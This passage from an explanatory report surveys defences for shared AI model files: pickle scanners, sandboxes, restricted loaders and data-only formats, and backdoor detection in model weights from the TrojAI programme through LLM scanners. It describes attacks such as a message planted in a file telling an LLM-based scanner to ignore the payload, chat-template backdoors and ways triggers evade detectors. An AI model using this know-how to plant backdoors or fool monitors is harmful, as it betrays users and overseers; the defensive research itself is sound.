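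The best version caught 87.5% of the malicious files held back for testing and flagged about 3% of the harmless ones. It also caught nine files built from published evasion techniques and five real malicious files from other sources. PickleScan and ModelScan each caught four of those five.

SafePickle did much worse on harmless files from elsewhere. When the researchers tested it on the PickleBall files, it caught 93% of the malicious ones but flagged 39% of the harmless ones. In the same test, PickleScan caught 97% and flagged 7%. Training SafePickle on part of the PickleBall collection lowered its false positive rate there to about 4%. It had apparently learned what harmless files looked like in one collection, and those in PickleBall looked different. A hub would face the same problem whenever a popular library changed the way it saves models.

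### Examining what a file does with a function

DITTO, which Qin and colleagues presented in October 2026, keeps a list of safe functions but does not treat other functions as proof of malice. It traces what the file would do with those functions and uses a language model to judge whether that makes sense as part of loading a model.

DITTO finds the pickle instructions by starting to open the file with the same library the user would use. This avoids the container problem, because the library can unpack its own formats. DITTO intercepts the instructions before Python runs any of them and works through them itself. It performs the routine ones, but where the file would import, call or alter something outside the safe list, it only records the step and puts a placeholder on the stack. If a later instruction uses the placeholder, DITTO records the connection. It can therefore follow an indirect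 reference to a function without running the function.

A full record can contain thousands of steps, most of them irrelevant. DITTO keeps only the risky steps and the earlier ones they depend on, which reduces the average record from 2,995 steps to 404. For one malicious file from Hugging Face, it reduced 258 steps to two, which imported a function that runs text as code, then gave it text to run. The language model receives the shortened record and returns a verdict with its reasons, so a person can check the verdict against the recorded steps.

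With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the language model, DITTO scanned every file in PickleBench and caught all 92 malicious ones in each of three runs. It wrongly flagged an average of seven of the 959 harmless files, or 0.7%. It cleared the YOLO and weather models because they used the risky functions only to assemble parts of the network. False alarms rose from seven to 50 when the language model received every step in the record instead of a shortened version.

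The three runs produced 20 false alarms in total. In seven of them, the language model described the file's behaviour as harmless but then judged the file malicious. In the other 13, the record had too little information to show that an unusual step was harmless, and the model defaulted to the same verdict.

DITTO takes about 4.2 seconds per file, nearly all of it spent running the language model, compared with roughly 0.2 seconds for the older scanners. At that speed, one computer could check about 20,000 files a day with DITTO, so cost should not prevent a hub from using it.

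The choice of language model matters more. When Qin and colleagues replaced DeepSeek's model with GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, or 26%. With Google's Gemini-3.1-flash-lite, it made no errors. The 24 files were harmless demonstrations, such as ones that ran a command to print a message. GPT-4.1-nano apparently classified them as safe because they did no damage, even though its instructions defined any action beyond loading the model as malicious. A hub would want to catch such files because the same method can usually be used to run harmful commands.

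These results come from DITTO's creators, and nobody else appears to have tested it yet. Even if future attacks resembled the 92 in PickleBench, a perfect score on so few files would be consistent with a true miss rate of up to about 3%. Two of the 92 were the indirect-reference files that the researchers made while designing DITTO to handle them. The tool also covers only pickle, not other formats that attackers have used, such as Keras. The user must also know which library should open an unusual file, because the wrong choice could leave some instructions unexamined.

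Using a language model as the judge also gives attackers a new target. The language model reads text from the malicious file, so an attacker can include a message telling it to ignore the payload. Qin and colleagues tried this with a payload among more than 800 recorded steps, but DITTO still caught the payload and described the message as a deceptive comment. They call the test preliminary and accept that an attack designed for a particular language model might succeed. An attacker could prepare one in private, because the default language model is openly available and the researchers have published their instructions to it.

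## What do sandboxes and safer file formats add?

Sandboxes can catch payloads that static scanners miss, and two recent ones raised no false alarms in their creators' tests. But a sandbox can't catch a payload that doesn't run while the file is in it. Safer loading software and file formats stop a model file from running hostile code, so nobody has to detect it. None of these measures protects against a backdoor in the weights.

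### How ModelShield tests a model

An attacker can disguise a payload in many ways, but to do damage the payload must request an action from the operating system, such as opening a file, starting a program or connecting to another computer. ModelShield, the tool used in the 2026 survey by Ali and Case, records these requests.

ModelShield first identifies which library the model needs. It then loads the model with that library and runs it on made-up input, such as a random image for a vision model or a sequence of tokens for a language model. Running the model matters because some payloads run only when someone uses it.

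Working out where each request came from is harder. Loading one PyTorch model can produce thousands of requests, many of them from the library or from other software on the computer. ModelShield replaces the library's loading and running functions with wrappers that do the same work but first label the current thread (a single line of execution within a program). A small program inside the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system) then adds that label to every request the thread makes. New threads and programs inherit the label from whatever started them, so ModelShield can trace a command shell back to the model that launched it, even through several programs in between.

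The label shows that a request happened because someone loaded or ran the model. The library's ordinary requests during loading also carry this label. To pick out the harmful ones, ModelShield compares the labelled requests with 195 patterns of harmful behaviour, each an ordered series of steps. Of these patterns, 83 describe information theft, and the rest cover attacks such as remote control, ransomware and cryptocurrency mining.

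Suppose a payload steals the private key that a user needs to log in to a server. The matching pattern has four steps:

1. The program opens the key file for reading.
2. It reads data from the file.
3. It connects to an outside address.
4. It sends data over that connection.

Besides the order of the steps, ModelShield checks that steps 1 and 2 involve the same file, that steps 3 and 4 use the same connection, and that the amount of data sent roughly matches the amount read, with some allowance for encodings that make data longer. It needs these checks because a harmless model might read a system file and then separately download its weights. Opening a sensitive file does not usually count as an attack by itself, since libraries sometimes do this for ordinary reasons.

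These patterns are still a denylist, but of behaviours instead of function names, so they can miss a new kind of behaviour. To look for gaps, Ali and Case gave GPT-5.5, an OpenAI language model, the records of 10,000 models that ModelShield had passed. GPT-5.5 found one model that ran an unexpected system command, and Ali and Case added a pattern for that behaviour. The model is one of the 41 in their survey. GPT-5.5 also raised false alarms, so a person had to review everything it flagged.

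### Are ModelShield's misses really misses?

In the PickleBall collection, ModelShield flagged none of the 252 harmless files but missed 37 of the 84 malicious ones. It caught all 29 files that Ali and Case took or built from published evasion techniques, because renaming a function or repackaging a payload does not change what the payload makes the operating system do.

| Why ModelShield did not flag the file | Files |
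|---|---|
| It ran but did nothing harmful | 23 |
| It needed a Python package that was not installed | 5 |
| It was made for Windows | 4 |
| It failed because of an error or a missing file | 4 |
| It was harmless, and the "malicious" label was wrong | 1 |

At face value, this is a false negative rate of 44%, compared with 6% for PickleScan on the same files. Much of the difference depends on what counts as malicious. Of the 23 files that ran without doing harm, 16 only printed a message and four wrote a small file where it could do no damage. Their makers had shown that they could run code on someone else's computer. A user who opened the files would have lost nothing, but a hub has more reason to block them because the same method could run a harmful command. That harmful version would be a new upload, though, and ModelShield could still catch it.

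The nine files that were run in the wrong environment are real misses, because they could have attacked a user with a different computer. ModelShield caught five of them after Ali and Case installed the missing packages, but a hub cannot know in advance what every uploaded model will need. Excluding the harmless, broken and mislabelled files leaves 56, of which ModelShield missed nine (16%) at first and four (7%) with the packages installed.

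It did worse on uploads from the hub, catching five of the eight malicious models in the separate check of 10,000. Two of the three misses were crashes. A hub could treat every crash as a failed test, but many harmless models also fail to load when a package is missing.

### Learning what normal models do

*Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2026) presents MOAT, a sandbox that takes the opposite approach to ModelShield. MOAT has an allowlist of the actions that a harmless model should perform and treats everything else as suspicious. Models made for the same library behave much more alike than ordinary programs such as text editors and web browsers, for which this approach would not work. For instance, a model that contacts a server while loading from a local file is suspicious whatever its purpose.

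The researchers ran about 1,600 harmless models and recorded what each model did. Before allowing an action, they checked by hand that an attacker could not abuse it. The finished lists of allowed actions are short, with four to 21 entries for each combination of library and stage of use.

They then tested MOAT on 77,974 model files from Hugging Face. It flagged 23, and manual inspection confirmed that all were malicious. This is strong evidence that MOAT raises few false alarms, but it doesn't show how many malicious files MOAT missed, because nobody inspected the files it passed. They had also left out 10,815 files, 12% of the total, that needed packages they had not installed.

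On the PickleBall files, MOAT again raised no false alarms. After the researchers removed three Windows payloads and corrected the wrong label, 80 malicious files remained, and MOAT missed 21 of them (26%). Eighteen of the 21 did little more than print a message. Digregorio and colleagues argue that none of the 21 threatens the user's computer. If those files count as harmless, MOAT missed no malicious files. MOAT apparently caught the files that wrote harmless text, because its allowlist approach flags unexpected actions even when they do no damage.

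*Malicious ML Model Detection by Learning Dynamic Behaviors* (Nambiar, Pradhan and Soremekun, 2026) describes a third sandbox, DynaHug, which learns normal behaviour automatically. It counts how often each kind of request occurs while a PyTorch model loads. It learns the usual counts from popular models made for one task, such as generating text, and flags any model whose counts differ too much. In a test on text-generation models, DynaHug caught all 25 real malicious models and 1,986 of 2,000 models into which the researchers had inserted payloads. It wrongly flagged one of 2,025 harmless models.

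When Ali and Case ran DynaHug on the PickleBall collection, it flagged all 336 files, both harmless and malicious. They attribute this to its training, since they used the version for text-generation models and the collection also contains models for images and speech. DynaHug is meant to be trained separately for each task, so this was a hard test. But the counts also depend on the computer and its software, as Nambiar and colleagues acknowledge, so DynaHug may need retraining wherever someone installs it.

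### What a test run can't show

A sandbox records only what happens during the test. A payload may run only on a certain date, with a particular input or on a different kind of computer, and a made-up test input is unlikely to trigger it. Some ordinary malware also checks whether it is running in a sandbox and does nothing if it is.

Digregorio and colleagues do not claim that MOAT can withstand such tricks, though they know of no model file that has used them outside a laboratory. Nambiar and colleagues assume that the attacker does not try to evade monitoring. Attackers have had little reason to evade it so far, because the hub's published checks mostly examine files without running them. If hubs adopted sandboxes, attackers would probably start testing their payloads against the sandboxes too.

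A sandbox that only loads the model misses even more. DynaHug stops at loading, and so did MOAT's large test on Hugging Face. Nearly half of the malicious models in the 2026 survey would have passed such a test, because their payloads ran only when the models were used.

Monitoring the model during real use would avoid the problem of the delayed payload. If MOAT ran on the user's own computer, it could stop the model at the first unexpected action, whatever triggered the payload. Digregorio and colleagues suggest this but have not built it, and they would need a faster way to record requests.

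Speed is a smaller obstacle. ModelShield takes an average of 17.8 seconds per model, so one copy can test about 4,900 models a day, and a hub could run many copies. In the timed tests, though, Ali and Case limited each file to 5 GB and each run to five minutes. A hub would need higher limits for the largest models.

A hub could also use a sandbox to check the alarms from static scanners. Nearly all of those alarms were false in the check of 10,000 models. Blocking only the models that ModelShield also flagged would have greatly reduced the false alarms but let through three of the eight malicious models. Ali and Case recommend using both kinds of tool, since a static scanner can find a payload that never runs in the sandbox.

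### Restricting what a pickle file can do

A restricted loader replaces the part of Python that opens pickle files. It checks each function a file references against an allowlist and blocks any that are not on it. The payload never runs, so it makes no difference whether it was made for Windows, needed a missing package or was set to run on a certain date.

PyTorch has a loader of this kind, called weights-only mode, which allows a small fixed set of functions for rebuilding tables of weights. It has been the default since PyTorch 2.6. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this mode on the files assembled for its own loader. Weights-only mode blocked all 84 malicious files but also rejected 95 of the 252 harmless ones (38%).

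That rejection rate is probably higher than most users would see, because the researchers chose libraries that define their own kinds of model object. They also sampled 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files, and 219 of them (15.4%) contained a model that weights-only mode could not load. People had downloaded those 219 repositories 79.6 million times in a month.

Rejections weaken the protection of PyTorch's weights-only mode because they give people a reason to turn it off. Flair, a library for analysing text, turns it off for its users because its models need functions outside PyTorch's list of allowed ones. Someone who loads a flair model may therefore lack this protection without having chosen to disable it.

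PickleBall reduces the problem by making a separate allowlist for each library. It starts with the kind of model object that the user expects, such as flair's tool for finding names in text. It then searches the library's source code for every type of object that such a model can contain and the functions needed to rebuild them, and it puts only those functions on the list. This takes a median of 14 seconds and only has to be repeated when the library changes.

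A saved model can contain things that the source code doesn't show, such as leftover training details that aren't needed to use the model. When a file refers to a function outside the allowed list, PickleBall substitutes an inert placeholder and stops the program only if something tries to use it. This lets many harmless models load without giving a payload a function to run.

PickleBall blocked all 84 malicious files and rejected 51 of the 252 harmless ones (20%), about half as many as weights-only mode. It loaded 17 of 18 flair models, while weights-only mode loaded none. Of the 51 rejected models, 44 were versions of YOLO. Kellas and colleagues found that many YOLO files refer to functions by names that differ from those in the library. Qin and colleagues also attribute the rejections to the general-purpose functions that lead static scanners to flag the same models.

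Fickling's loading mode passed 99% of safe files in its developers' test but apparently passed far fewer in the PickleBall collection. Digregorio and colleagues report that Fickling blocked every malicious file there but also 96 of 254 harmless ones (38%).

A restricted loader's safety also depends on which functions it allows. An attacker might combine several permitted functions to do something harmful. Kellas and colleagues know of no such attack on PickleBall, but they have not shown that one is impossible.

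### Formats that hold only data

Safetensors, which Hugging Face released in September 2022, goes further than a restricted loader. A safetensors file holds the values of the weights, which the user's software copies into a network it has already built. The format has no instruction for importing or calling a function, so an attacker can't put one in the file. GGUF, a format from August 2023 for running language models efficiently, also stores data in a fixed layout, with a list of settings followed by the weights.

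The safetensors format removes a class of attack instead of detecting it. A scanner has to classify a pickle file's instructions as harmful or safe, and an attacker can keep changing the file until the scanner misclassifies it. Changing a safetensors file cannot turn a weight into a command, so an attacker would need a bug in the software that reads the file. Independent security reviewers have examined safetensors for such bugs.

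The protection works only if the user's software opens the data-only copy. Kellas and colleagues report that repositories offering both pickle and safetensors had 1.7 billion monthly downloads in March 2025. Repositories with only pickle had more than 400 million, and they included 29 of the hub's 100 most downloaded models. Users of those models could not avoid pickle unless someone converted the files.

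### What a data-only format leaves open

Storing the weights in safetensors does not protect users from custom Python code in the same repository. Digregorio and colleagues point out that when only the weights are shared, users must instead trust the code that goes with them. A restricted pickle loader does not help either, because this code is not in a pickle file.

Attackers can also use the prompt template. A GGUF file usually contains both the template and the weights, and the software that runs the model loads the template automatically. Anyone with ordinary editing tools can change the template without retraining the model, according to *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*. ModelShield and MOAT would probably record nothing unusual, because the change affects the text the model receives, not its requests to the operating system. A hub could still compare the template with the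 one from the model's original publisher.

Some formats also store a computation graph, which lists the operations that the library performs when the model runs. TensorFlow's SavedModel format stores this graph as data, but some of TensorFlow's operations can read or write files or use the network. An attack called TensorAbuse combines such operations to steal files or give an outsider access to the computer. Sandboxes help here, since ModelShield and MOAT each caught all four published versions of the attack, while static scanners could not tell them from harmless models. ONNX, another common format, also has operations that an attacker could misuse in some settings. Kellas and colleagues knew of no real-world attacks through either format in 2025.

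The safety of a file format also depends on the software that reads it. In early 2025, researchers disclosed a flaw in Keras that let a crafted model file run code during loading, even with the library's "safe mode" on. Hugging Face added detection rules from Protect AI for that flaw, but weeks later other scanners on the hub still missed files that exploited it.

Digregorio and colleagues collected eight published flaws, seven in Keras and one in PyTorch, and found another in Keras while studying harmless models. MOAT caught all 27 attacks they built from these nine flaws, without a rule for any of them. Users can also protect themselves against a known flaw, such as the 2026 configuration flaw in Transformers, by updating the software.

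Sandboxes and safer file formats do not remove backdoors from a model's weights. Kellas et al. and Digregorio et al. both exclude manipulated weights from the attacks their tools are meant to stop. Converting a backdoored model from pickle to safetensors removes any payload in the pickle file but copies every weight unchanged, so the model still responds to the backdoor's trigger.

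## Can a backdoor be found by examining a model's weights?

Examining a model's weights can sometimes reveal a backdoor. In the largest test so far, the best detectors reached an AUROC above 0.9 on most kinds of model, but the conditions were favourable. Most of the models were small, their backdoors worked reliably, and the people who built the detectors usually had labelled examples made in the same way. When these conditions changed, some detectors did little better than guessing.

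In 2020, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, began a programme called TrojAI to test whether backdoors can be found by examining a model's weights. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) gives the final results. The programme assumed that the user has a finished model from someone else and cannot see its training data, as on a model hub.

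### How TrojAI tested detectors

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and its partners trained 19,264 models for the programme, about half of them with backdoors. They released the models in rounds, and most rounds covered a single kind of model. The first rounds, in 2020, used image classifiers, which sort pictures into categories. Later rounds covered text models, object detectors, malware detectors, agents that move around simple simulated worlds and, from 2024, language models. The largest model had 9 billion weights.

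To plant a backdoor in an image classifier, the testers added a trigger, such as a small polygon or a photo filter, to some of the training images and relabeled those images as the category an attacker would want. They trained models from scratch where they could, but this would have cost too much for the language models, so they fine-tuned existing ones.

Most rounds had three sets of models. Research teams built their detectors using the training set, which had labels showing which models had backdoors. NIST kept the test set private and ran the teams' software on it using machines with no internet connection, so teams could not inspect the test models by hand. It posted the scores on a public leaderboard. Because a team could submit about twice a day, it might gradually tune its detector to the test set, so NIST also kept a holdout set to check for this.

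NIST left out models that performed poorly at their ordinary task, as well as backdoored models whose triggers failed too often. Otherwise a detector might have scored well by recognising bad training instead of backdoors. These exclusions made the scores easier to interpret, but they also made detection easier than it would be on a hub, where people upload models of every quality.

NIST first scored detectors with a measure that heavily penalised confident mistakes. Teams responded by avoiding extreme probabilities, which improved their scores without improving their detectors. The programme then switched to AUROC, which depends only on how a detector ranks the models.

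### Looking for traces in the weights

Weight analysis assumes that planting a backdoor leaves a statistical trace. A typical detector works like this:

1. It summarises each table of weights in the model with a few dozen numbers, such as the smallest and largest weight, the average, the spread and how lopsided the distribution is. It often adds singular values, which measure the strength of the main patterns in a table.
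2. It does the same for a set of reference models, some clean and some backdoored.
3. A classifier, often a large collection of decision trees, learns which combinations of these numbers separate the two groups.
4. The detector calculates the same numbers for a suspect model, and the classifier returns a probability that it has a backdoor.

Researchers don't have to specify in advance what a backdoor's trace in the weights looks like, but in one case they know why it appears. The last layer of an image classifier has one row of weights for each category, and the classifier picks the category with the highest score. If a trigger is meant to make it label every image "cat", the "cat" score must be the highest whatever else is in the picture. Training therefore tends to build up large positive weights in the "cat" row. A team at the University of California San Diego added up the weights in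 each row and used a standard statistical test to check whether one total stood out.

Another team trained a simple classifier on the 1,000 weights that best distinguished clean models from backdoored ones. When all the models had been fine-tuned from the same original, the team first subtracted the original's weights, leaving only the changes from fine-tuning. This method reached an AUROC of 0.99 on the image classifiers of September 2022.

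The method works less well on models trained from scratch, because their internal units can be in any order. The team therefore sorted the weights in each table by value before comparing them. On models from a separate competition, sorting raised the AUROC from 0.54 to 0.87 for classifiers of handwritten digits and from 0.44 to 0.90 for classifiers of traffic signs. But sorting discards each weight's position, which is useful information when the models share an origin. On one group of fine-tuned image classifiers, it lowered the AUROC from 1.00 to 0.80.

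Weight analysis is fast because it does not run the suspect model, and it needs no sample inputs or guess about the trigger. A backdoor detector from the International Computer Science Institute took about ten minutes to check a whole round of malware-detection models.

The main weakness of weight analysis is that backdoors are harder to detect in larger models. A small network uses most of its capacity for its ordinary task, so a backdoor has to change some weights noticeably. In a large network, which has spare capacity, the same backdoor can be spread across many tiny changes, each within the normal variation between models. When ICSI's researchers kept the task and trigger the same but used larger networks, detection became less accurate. Reese and colleagues caution that the networks also differed in design, which could explain part of the decline. A larger model also produces more statistics,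 so the classifier needs more reference models to learn which statistics matter.

Training reference models takes a lot of computing time. NIST's image classifiers each took five to ten hours on a high-end graphics processor, so a set of 300 would take 1,500 to 3,000 hours. A hub would need a new set for each family of models it checked. Even then, the detector would report only a probability, not a trigger that someone could test. Compressing a model for ordinary use can also change its weights in ways that hide a backdoor or look like one.

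### Searching for the trigger

Trigger inversion looks for an input that activates the backdoor. The best-known version is Neural Cleanse, published in 2019 for image classifiers. It assumes that getting a clean model to label an arbitrary picture "cat" requires changing much of the picture, while a small patch is enough if the model has a backdoor that leads to "cat".

Neural Cleanse takes one category at a time and searches for the smallest change that sends pictures from every other category to it. The change has two parts. The mask, m, gives each pixel a number from 0 (leave it alone) to 1 (replace it), and the pattern, p, contains the replacement colours. For a picture x, the altered picture is

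altered x = (1 − m) × x + m × p

The search adjusts m and p to make the following total as small as possible:

(average error in predicting the chosen category) + λ × (sum of all the values in m)

The first term pushes the model's output towards the chosen category on a set of clean pictures. The second keeps the mask small, and λ sets the balance between them. At each step, the software calculates which small changes to m and p would reduce the total most, then makes them.

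This produces one candidate trigger for every category, even in a clean model. Neural Cleanse then checks whether one of them is unusually small. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) gives the calculation, which compares the smallest candidate with the median. Suppose a model has seven categories and the masks have these sizes:

| Category | Mask size | Distance from the median of 50 |
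|---|---|---|
| cat | 9 | 41 |
| ship | 44 | 6 |
| airplane | 48 | 2 |
| deer | 50 | 0 |
| car | 52 | 2 |
| dog | 55 | 5 |
| bird | 61 | 11 |

The median of the distances is 5. Multiplying it by 1.4826 gives 7.4, an estimate of the normal spread that one extreme value cannot distort much. The smallest mask is 41 below the median mask size, and dividing by 7.4 gives an anomaly index of 5.5. Neural Cleanse treats a model as backdoored if the index is above 2, according to *BadEncoder* (2021), so it would flag this one and name "cat" as the attacker's category. If the mask for "cat" had been 46, the index would have been about 1.0 and the model would have passed.

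A cut-off of 2 is not very strict. If mask sizes in clean models followed a bell curve, about one in five clean ten-category models would have a mask that small by chance. *Pick your Poison* (2023) reports that the search can also settle on a poor solution and miss the simple patches it was designed to find.

TrojAI teams adapted the method to models for which the original was too slow or did not work. Neural Cleanse completes a search for every category, whereas K-Arm, from a team led by Purdue University, keeps switching to whichever category looks most promising. K-Arm cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with Neural Cleanse and another older tool. Object detectors were even harder to scan because one picture contains many possible objects and positions. Existing scanners took an average of 50 hours per model, when the time limit was ten minutes. The Purdue team's ODSCAN finished in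 a few hundred seconds by quickly dropping the least promising combinations.

Words can't be adjusted in small steps the way pixels can, so this kind of search doesn't work directly on text. PICCOLO, also from the Purdue team, replaces the unknown trigger word with a probability for every word in the vocabulary and adjusts those probabilities instead. It then checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to any of the most likely words. It doesn't have to recover the exact trigger, and it reached an AUROC of about 0.9 in tests on 3,839 models.

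An attacker can also make the trigger harder to find. TrojAI researchers built an attack called GRASP that changes how the model responds to inputs close to the trigger, so that a detector searching in small steps is no longer led towards it. GRASP evaded detectors that search this way, and the backdoor still worked.

### Results by kind of model

The table shows the best AUROC that Reese and colleagues report for each approach in their chapters on the two methods. A dash means those chapters give no figure.

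| Kind of model | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion and related methods |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers, 2020–21 (four rounds) | – | 0.91 to 0.93 |
| Image classifiers, September 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Object detectors, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Object detectors, February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Text models, 2021 (four rounds) | – | 0.92 to 0.95 |
| Text models, January 2022 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
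| Question-answering models, August 2023 | 0.97 | – |
| PDF malware detectors, December 2022 | 0.99 | – |
| Android malware detectors, November 2023 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Detectors of malicious network traffic, February 2024 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Agents in simulated worlds, 2023 (two rounds) | 0.95 and 1.00 | 1.00 in both |
| Language models, April 2024 | – | 1.00 |

A few methods in the right-hand column do not reconstruct a trigger. For the simulated agents, for example, a team led by SRI International measured how strongly each part of the agent's view affected its decisions, and found that backdoored agents showed too little aversion to the lava they were supposed to avoid.

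These are the best results, and teams using similar methods often did much worse. On the image classifiers of February 2021, the top team using trigger inversion scored 0.93, while another scored 0.61. Even a detector with a high AUROC can report unusable probabilities. ICSI's detector scored 0.72 on the network-traffic models, which is better than chance, but it gave high probabilities to wrong answers so often that answering "50%" every time would have scored better on the programme's original measure.

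The perfect score on language models comes from testing only 12. If six had backdoors, catching all six would be consistent with a true miss rate of up to 39%, at 95% confidence. The backdoors were also fairly simple, with one fixed sentence triggering another as the response.

### Detectors fitted to one round

Scores for detecting backdoors in object detectors can depend heavily on which models are tested. The August 2022 round used two network designs and a single dataset, and the method based on 1,000 individual weights scored 0.96. The February 2023 round used more varied designs and data, and no version of that method scored above 0.56. ODSCAN, which searches for a trigger in each model separately, lost much less accuracy.

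NIST measured this effect directly by running detectors from each of three rounds of image classifiers on the models from the other two. Detectors from the earliest round generalized only a little to the next round and poorly to the last. One team's detector did well on its own round and badly on both others. The Purdue team's detectors improved over time, and some from the last round also did well on the earliest round's models and reasonably well on the middle round's.

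NIST also compared each detector's results on the training, test and holdout sets. Three early submissions from the Purdue team did very well on the training models but poorly on the other two sets, which suggests the detectors had partly memorised the training models. Later versions did worse on the training set and better on the others. Scores on the test set were not much better than on the holdout set, so NIST found no sign that teams had tuned their detectors to the hidden test models.

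Accuracy also varied within rounds. Among the image classifiers of September 2022, one team's detectors correctly judged 95% of models built on the ResNet-50 design but only 67% of those built on MobileNet. The better detectors in that round correctly judged about 87% of models with more than 15 categories and 76% of those with fewer. They also found backdoors triggered by photo filters, which change the whole picture, more easily than those triggered by small patches. In the August 2022 round of object-detection models, accuracy was 67% on models whose trigger made them mislabel an object and 89% on the others.

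A hub would face all of this variety at once, without knowing which features of a new upload will matter. It would also have to keep its detectors up to date. When NIST tried to run older detectors on the image classifiers of September 2022, the detectors could not load the models because the PyTorch library had changed.

### Weaker backdoors

TrojAI's official rounds used backdoors with high attack success rates, but an attacker may not need a high rate. If thousands of people use a model, or the attacker can try again, a trigger that works a third of the time may be enough. A weaker backdoor also takes fewer poisoned examples to plant and might leave a fainter trace. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute therefore tested the detectors on models that NIST had trained but left out of the official sets, partly because their triggers failed too often.

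The first test used question-answering models. To enter the official August 2023 round, a backdoored model had to score above 0.75 out of 1 both on ordinary questions and on giving the attacker's answer when the trigger was present. The researchers chose models that met the first requirement but not the second. Most scored between 0.1 and 0.4 with the trigger, and none scored above 0.6. The researchers then measured how well each detector submitted up to March 2024 separated these models from the round's clean models.

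Most detectors did slightly worse than before, but the median drop in AUROC was less than 0.05. Detectors with high original scores did not drop noticeably more than the rest, so their success had not depended on strong backdoors. At least for these models, making the trigger less reliable did little to hide the backdoor.

The second test, on language models, turned out differently. In the official April 2024 round, every trigger in a backdoored model had to work more than 95% of the time, and the model had to keep a minimum score on a general knowledge test. The researchers found 12 models that passed the knowledge test but whose triggers all worked less than 95% of the time. Detectors for language models took longer to run, so the researchers tested only each team's best one as of 1 July 2024. Four of these detectors had perfect scores on the official models, but their results on the weaker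 backdoors varied widely, and the worst of the four did about as well as guessing.

The size of the fall is uncertain because so few models were tested. Still, a perfect score in the official round did not guarantee a good score here, even though the trigger of a "weaker" backdoor could still work 90% of the time. Reese and colleagues do not explain why scores fell more for the language-model detectors. One possible reason is that some of these detectors look for a fixed response that the model gives with near certainty, and a less reliable backdoor makes that response less certain.

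The official scores for language models apply only to triggers that work nearly every time, and an attacker can choose to make a trigger less reliable.

### Natural trojans

A clean model can also have a trigger. If most of the cows in its training pictures stand on grass, a classifier may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow, and a patch of grass might then make it report a cow that is not there. Reese and colleagues call such shortcuts natural trojans. Someone who discovers one may be able to use it like a backdoor, even though nobody planted it.

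Trigger inversion also finds these shortcuts, because it searches for any small change that controls the model's output. When *Pick your Poison* applied Neural Cleanse to a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures, the search produced a near-perfect trigger for "airplane", although nobody had poisoned that category. The trigger looked like an airplane, so the model was arguably correct to classify pictures containing it as airplanes.

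The Purdue team's Ex-Ray tries to separate natural triggers from planted ones by checking which features they use. It first identifies the internal features the model normally uses to tell two categories apart. Suppose a face classifier distinguishes Alex from Brian by their noses. When a candidate trigger makes the model label Alex as Brian, Ex-Ray classifies the trigger as natural if it changes the nose features and as planted if it works through unrelated features. Adding this check to Neural Cleanse improved its accuracy by 25%.

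A trigger's success rate is a less useful guide. In object detectors, patches that exploit a clean model's natural weaknesses can work more than 50% of the time. The triggers that ODSCAN reconstructs from real backdoors often work only 50% to 70% of the time, because the reconstruction is imperfect. The two ranges overlap, so ODSCAN also uses the model's confidence in each wrong answer.

Natural trojans make the false positive rate depend on the scanner's purpose. Suppose a scanner flags ten of 100 models that nobody has tampered with, and six of the ten have a shortcut that an attacker could exploit. If the aim is to catch dishonest publishers, all ten are false alarms, a rate of 10%. If the aim is to keep exploitable models out of use, only four are false alarms, a rate of 4%. TrojAI counted only planted backdoors, so it penalized detectors for finding a real weakness in a clean model.

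A user could reasonably reject a flagged model in either case. But before accusing a publisher of planting a backdoor, a hub needs to know which kind it has found, and it may not be able to tell from the weights alone, as with the abusive-language model that CLIBE flagged.

False alarms of this kind may be more common on a hub than they were in TrojAI. NIST trained many of its models on deliberately misleading inputs, which makes natural shortcuts less common. The Purdue team found many more of these shortcuts in a round without this training. Publishers on a hub don't have to train their models this way.

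### What the programme concluded

Reese and colleagues consider trigger inversion more successful overall than weight analysis, especially as the models grew larger, but it takes much more computing. Weight analysis works best on small models when plenty of reference models are available. One team suggested using weight analysis as a quick first check and trigger inversion to confirm the result, since a working trigger is evidence that a person can test.

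Combining detectors from several teams also gave better results than combining those from one team, probably because different methods make different mistakes. The improvement was less reliable on the holdout models. Adapting a method to another kind of model usually took substantial work, and false positives remained a problem throughout the programme.

A model cannot necessarily be repaired safely once a backdoor is found. The programme's later rounds tested ways of removing backdoors. Some greatly reduced the attack success rate, but none could guarantee that the backdoor was gone. The programme therefore recommends combining several safeguards, including checks on a model's origin and monitoring after deployment.

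Reese and colleagues are much more pessimistic about large language models than the perfect scores from April 2024 would suggest. They call these models a "security crisis" and describe traditional detection methods as "obsolete and computationally infeasible" for them. An image classifier might have ten categories to search, whereas a language model can produce an almost unlimited number of responses to an almost unlimited number of inputs. The programme did not test models with tens or hundreds of billions of weights, or models trained for step-by-step reasoning.

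One of its experiments suggests that language models contain traces of a backdoor, at least while it is active. Researchers trained simple classifiers on the numbers that 40 backdoored models computed internally as they processed text. These classifiers could usually tell when the trigger had switched the backdoor on, with an average AUROC of 0.935 at the best layer for each backdoor. But the researchers had to train them on examples containing the trigger, which someone scanning an unknown model does not have.

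Some of the programme's researchers also built language models in which a whole topic, such as computer science, triggered the backdoor. A method that searches for one particular trigger phrase would have no such phrase to find in these models.

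## How well do backdoor scanners work on large language models?

Scanners can find most backdoors in language models when the trigger always produces the same response. In its creators' tests, BAIT made two mistakes on 122 models, and Microsoft's scanner found 36 of 41 backdoored models without flagging any of 13 clean ones. But most of those backdoors were simple and worked nearly every time. Detection is harder when the response varies, or when the trigger is a meaning rather than a particular string. A recent method for such cases ranks suspicious topics but doesn't decide whether the model has a backdoor.

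### Why searching for the trigger fails

Trigger inversion on an image classifier searches one category at a time, but a language model has no short list of outputs to search. *BAIT*, by Shen, Cheng and colleagues, points out that Llama-2-7B picks each token from a vocabulary of 32,000, so a seven-token response could be any of 32,000⁷ (about 3 × 10³¹) sequences.

Even a scanner that knew the attacker's target response would struggle to find the trigger. Text is hard to adjust in small steps, and the trigger has to work on every prompt, so a string that produces the response to one prompt is only weak evidence of a trigger. The search also has to get each token of the response right, because one wrong token can change the text that follows.

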